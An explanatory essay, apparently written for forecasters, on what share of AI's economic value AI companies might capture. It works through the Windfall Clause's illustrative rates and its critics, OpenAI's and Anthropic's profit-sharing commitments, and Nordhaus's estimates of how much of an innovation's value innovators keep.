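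Forecasters should give a range as well as a median, and should answer separately for AGI in 2028, 2032 and 2036. Otherwise, as with Barnett's question, two people who agree that the share will be 0.5% if AGI comes in 2028 and 5% if it comes in 2036 could give very different overall answers because they expect different dates.

If a system had passed in the third quarter of 2026, the calculation would have been possible but unreliable, because the figure for OpenAI comes from an anonymous source. After partner fees, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning roughly $97 billion a year, or 0.08% of the World Bank's figure for world GDP in 2025, before adding the other firms. The question resolves at least a year after a system passes because OpenAI may have published accounts for its stock market listing by then.

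## How much of AI's value its companies would keep

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit by contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach a set fraction of gross world product. This commitment matters only if AI companies keep much of the value that AI creates, but innovators have usually kept very little of the value they create.

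### Thresholds and payments

The proposal works like an income tax with rising rates, where each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket. Profit means income before tax. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $110 trillion.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In today's dollars | Fraction given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | up to $110 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
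| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | above $11 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits of $2.2 trillion, or 2% of world output, would owe nothing on the first $110 billion, $9.9 billion on the next $990 billion and $220 billion on the last $1.1 trillion. In total it would owe about $230 billion, a little over 10% of its profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues offered these rates only as an illustration. A typical large American company already gives about 1% of its profits to charity, and 20% is slightly below the US corporate tax rate. They wanted companies to owe small amounts early, because a company that has already paid would find it harder to argue later that it never meant the contract seriously.

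They chose a share of world output instead of a dollar sum because AI might make the economy grow very quickly, and a profit that looks enormous today could then look ordinary. In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, owes $488 billion. In today's $110 trillion economy, the company would owe $790 billion on the same profit (ignoring inflation), because that profit would be a much larger share of output.

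O'Keefe and colleagues use profits equal to 1% of world output as a rough threshold for a "windfall". An earlier version, *The Windfall Clause* by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), defined a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. So the 1% threshold rests on another assumed link between AI companies' size and what AI can do.

AGI could easily arrive while the leading company's profits are far below that threshold. At a 20% profit margin, which O'Keefe and colleagues call unusually high, a company would need revenue equal to 5% of world output, or $5.5 trillion, to earn profits equal to 1%. If Anthropic's revenue grows sevenfold a year until the end of 2027, it will reach about $780 billion. At a 20% margin, the company would make $156 billion in profit and owe less than $500 million.

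### Objections to the clause

O'Keefe and colleagues agreed that windfall profits were unlikely, which they thought made signing more appealing. They supposed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning the 2060 profits in their example and then owing $488 billion a year forever. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, they put the expected cost of signing at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They thought American law would allow directors to sign, because courts judge a decision by its expected cost at the time.

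The promise gets more expensive as AGI gets closer. Suppose a company today sees a 10% chance that it will owe $230 billion every year from 2031. At the same discount rate, signing would cost it roughly $150 billion, or about 9% of Anthropic's market value in early December 2026.

A company that owed such sums would have a strong motive to look for loopholes. In a 2020 critique later posted as *jan leike on the windfall clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike imagined a company with annual profits of $11 trillion and argued that it could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. If the contract had cost $10 million to draft, the company could outspend its drafters a million to one. Leike doubted that courts had ever dealt with such a mismatch. Even when McDonald's sued two penniless campaigners over a leaflet, it outspent them by less than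 a thousand to one.

Leike's figure of $10 trillion would fit a clause that takes everything above $1 trillion. Under the illustrative rates, the company would owe about $2 trillion and could still outspend the drafters 200,000 to one. A better reply, from a commenter, is that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once the best lawyers have studied all the evidence, another trillion dollars may hardly affect the verdict.

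O'Keefe and colleagues considered several loopholes. If a company moved its profits to a subsidiary, the contract could count the subsidiary's profits too. If it sold its AI to a company that hadn't signed, the sale price would count as profit.

A developer might also break the contract. *the windfall clause has a remedies problem* argues that the law may offer no satisfactory remedy. For example, a court might base damages on what the promise was worth when the company signed it. In the 2060 example, the company could then pay $649 million instead of $488 billion a year.

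Another critic worried about who would control the money. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) argues that the clause would mainly benefit chief executives. A chief executive who owns 10% of a company is normally entitled to 10% of its profits. If the company gives away half its profits, that share falls to 5%, but the chief executive may get to choose which causes receive the other 50%. This could make chief executives more eager to win the race to AGI and more afraid of losing it to a rival with opposite politics. Agreeing on the recipients in advance would reduce this problem. A commenter pointed out that O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested paying a trust that the developer does not control, but the critic expected managers to heavily influence how the trust was set up.

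Governments could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that this might be better, and suggested that a well-designed global tax could replace the clause. But the clause is voluntary, so it needs only a few companies to agree. The money could also go to people in any country, while a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

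OpenAI and Anthropic have made related promises, though neither depends on a share of world output. Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income* describes OpenAI's structure in 2023, when its first investors could earn at most a hundred times their investment and any further profit went to the nonprofit that controlled the company. *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) announced that, under a planned new structure, the nonprofit would own a stake worth more than $100 billion.

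Anthropic's promise is closer to the Windfall Clause because it can grow with the company's value. On October 18, 2026, Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if shareholders approved. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, the board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had not yet disclosed. The initial 5% and donations by founders and employees would together commit about 20% of the company's shares to public purposes.

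The size of the fund depends heavily on what "every 50%" means. Suppose Anthropic's value rises to ten times the baseline and the board makes every addition it can. If an addition is allowed each time the value rises by half the baseline, the board makes 18 additions and the fund ends up with 41% of the shares. If each addition requires a value 50% above the last step, the board makes five and the fund ends up with 15%.

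O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested basing payments on market value, because shareholders would object if managers tried to keep it low. But Anthropic does not compare its value with the size of the economy, so general inflation could also trigger additions to the fund. Anthropic will own the fund outright, so the objection about control is relevant here too. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* reports that AI companies had not decided who would choose the beneficiaries.

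### How much innovators have kept

A company that keeps half of the value it creates must create $2.2 trillion a year to earn a windfall profit of $1.1 trillion. If it keeps 2%, it must create $55 trillion, half of today's world output.

The 2% comes from the economist William Nordhaus. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises his work, which estimated the share of new technology's value that went to innovators in the United States between 1948 and 2001, using data on all private business outside farming. When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can keep the saving as profit until competitors catch up and force it to lower its price. Nordhaus therefore looked for profits beyond the normal return on investment and risk.

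His model has three inputs: how fast innovation raises productivity, what fraction of the gain innovators receive in the first year, and how fast their extra profits then shrink. In a simple version,

extra profit / sales = productivity growth × first-year fraction / yearly rate of shrinkage.

If productivity grows by 2% a year, innovators receive half of the gain at first, and their extra profits shrink by 10% a year, those profits equal 10% of sales. (NBER's summary gives 2% for this example, but it also says that these profits are half of the return to capital, which here is 20% of output.)

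Nordhaus estimated that innovators received 7% of an innovation's value to society in the first year and that this share shrank by 20% a year. If an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever, the innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third, while society still receives $100 each year. Nordhaus put the innovator's share over the whole life of the innovation at 2.2%. Discounting future years at about 9% reproduces this figure.

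Average corporate profits support a low estimate of the share of AI's value that its companies would keep. Over about 40 years, American companies outside finance earned 5.9% a year after tax on their capital, which was close to what the capital cost them. That leaves little room for large extra profits from innovation.

The share of value that companies keep varies widely between industries. Drug companies have strong patents and may keep a large part of the value they create, while better weather forecasts mostly benefit the public. Nordhaus saw some evidence that computer and internet companies kept even less than average, because new companies could enter easily and copying information costs little.

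Nordhaus also thought that investors in the dot-com boom might have overestimated how much of the value they created technology companies could keep. The companies' market value rose by about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. That would have made sense if they could keep 90% of the value they created, but his estimates justified a rise of only $400 billion. AI investors could be making the same mistake even if they are right about how useful AI will be.

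The 2.2% is probably too low for the year AGI arrives, because competitors will have had little time to catch up. If the value of AI triples every year, two thirds of it is less than a year old. If companies keep 7% of new value and that share falls by 20% a year, as Nordhaus estimated, they would keep about 6.4% of that year's total.

### From $10 trillion of value to company income

Forecasters have usually assumed a higher figure for AI. In a rough 2025 calculation, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's products make people 10% more productive at tasks they can do remotely, and that OpenAI keeps 10% of the gain. Those tasks account for about $22 trillion of world output, so the gain would be $2.2 trillion and OpenAI's share $220 billion. Epoch AI called its inputs speculative, but cited an estimate that consumers' benefit from AI, beyond what they pay, is about ten times AI revenue. That would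 give sellers about 9% of the total value. Greenblatt similarly guessed that AI adds ten times its revenue to GDP.

The table applies three fractions to $10 trillion of value a year. The last column shows what a company would owe under the Windfall Clause if all the income were its profit.

| Fraction kept | Basis | Company income | Share of world output | Windfall payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
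| 2% | Nordhaus, rounded | $0.2 trillion | 0.2% | $0.9 billion |
| 10% | Epoch AI and Greenblatt | $1 trillion | 0.9% | $8.9 billion |
| 50% | A hypothetical dominant seller | $5 trillion | 4.5% | $790 billion |

Nordhaus counted only extra profit, while Epoch AI and Greenblatt estimated revenue, which also covers chips, staff, electricity and a normal return to investors. If those costs take 80% of revenue, a company that receives 10% of the value as revenue keeps 2% as extra profit. So the two figures are compatible, and 10% is the better guess for forecasting AI revenue. It is still a guess, because nobody has measured the total value AI creates.

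A company would need a very unusual advantage to keep half of the value. The next table shows what fraction of an innovation's total value its seller keeps, using Nordhaus's approach and the same 9% discount rate.

| Extra profit lost each year | 7% kept in first year | 30% kept in first year | 90% kept in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (half every six months) | 0.75% | 3% | 10% |
| 20% (Nordhaus's estimate) | 2% | 9% | 28% |
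| 5% | 4.5% | 19% | 58% |

A seller keeps more than half of the value only if it receives nearly all of it at first and competitors take many years to catch up.

### Competition, chips and margins

Competitors may catch up with AI developers much faster than that. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If these match the best models within a few months, a developer can charge a high price only for its newest model. Anthropic's sales fit this pattern, since they come mostly from recent models. Rivals can also catch up by training on a model's answers, as some of Anthropic's customers probably do.

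Korinek and McKelvey estimate that prices fall by 94% a year, but falling prices have hurt developers less than that figure might suggest. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by only about 3%, probably because many customers moved to newer models instead of buying the old ones at lower prices.

Anthropic also seems to earn a good margin on inference, or running its models for customers. In the first half of 2026, inference took less than half of its spending on computing. After paying for inference and sales partners' fees, the company had at least 56% of its revenue left to cover everything else. It still made an operating loss, largely because it spends so much on training and research. It could save most of that money by no longer developing new models, but customers would then leave for better ones. High margins on each sale are therefore compatible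 with Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep little in the end.

So far, a large part of the money spent on AI has gone to chip makers. At its October 2026 pace, Nvidia keeps around $350 billion a year after production costs, more than two and a half times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of that money came from investors and from technology companies' other businesses, so it is not evidence of how the industry will divide customers' payments once AI has to pay for itself. Still, it shows that AI could be very profitable for companies other than the developers.

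### How developers could keep more

A shortage of chips can also protect developers that have secured a supply. An open-weight model is free to download, but a company needs computing power to run it for millions of customers. If chips are scarce, the company may be unable to undercut OpenAI or Anthropic even with an equally good model. But chip makers and cloud firms can raise their prices too, so developers benefit most when they own their chips or have long contracts at fixed prices.

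Scale is another advantage. O'Keefe and colleagues expected AI to favour a few large companies, because training is expensive but serving another customer costs little, and because a model can apply what it learns in one field to others. They thought each industry might instead have its own monopoly if skills didn't transfer well. Among dedicated developers, the market is already concentrated in OpenAI and Anthropic, but two similar companies can still compete hard on price, particularly with Google selling models too.

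Developers could keep far more by entering other industries. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 to review a contract, and a developer sells access to a model that can do the same work for $20. The developer receives 2% of the value. If it instead opens its own legal service and charges $500, it receives 50%. But another company with an equally good model could charge $400, and competition would keep pushing the price down towards $20.

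The developer could hold its price at $500 for longer by restricting access to its best model. Other legal services would have to use weaker AI, and rival labs could not train on the model's answers. But the developer would give up sales to everyone else. This would make sense if it could earn more from a few industries than from selling the model to every industry, and if no rival was about to release something as good.

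In 2025, ChatGPT subscriptions brought in about 75% of OpenAI's revenue, but Epoch AI reported that the company expected ChatGPT to provide only half of a projected $100 billion in 2028. Epoch AI thought OpenAI would probably compete for the advertising and shopping revenue that now goes to Google, Amazon and Meta. If it succeeded, AI developers' share of world output would rise even if AI added little to total output. The share can therefore grow without developers keeping a larger fraction of the value that AI creates.

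### The largest companies so far

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profits above 1% of world output, and they found no company in history that had earned one. When they wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1%. The Future of Life Institute, which has researched a global fund to hold windfall profits, noted that even the most profitable company was several hundred billion dollars short of 1%. Nvidia, with profits of $350 billion, is still about $750 billion short.

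| Company | Measure | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2018 | Profit | 0.06% |
| Saudi Aramco, about 2018 | Profit | more than 0.1% |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Annualized revenue | 0.07% |
| Nvidia, October 2026 | Annualized revenue | 0.4% |
| Walmart, recent | Revenue | 0.6% |
| Larsen's upper bound for the leading company at AGI | Revenue | 9% |

Walmart's value added, meaning its contribution to output, is much smaller than its revenue because it spends most of that revenue on the goods it resells. An AI developer with revenue equal to 1% of world output would have higher sales than Walmart, and if it owned its data centres, it would probably lead by a wider margin in value added.

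These precedents make a share of several percent for one company look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about AGI than about ordinary products. Demand for groceries limits Walmart's growth and demand for oil limits Aramco's, while an AGI developer could sell to almost every industry. But Aramco's profits depend on oil fields that competitors cannot copy, and a developer would need a similarly lasting advantage to keep profits that large.
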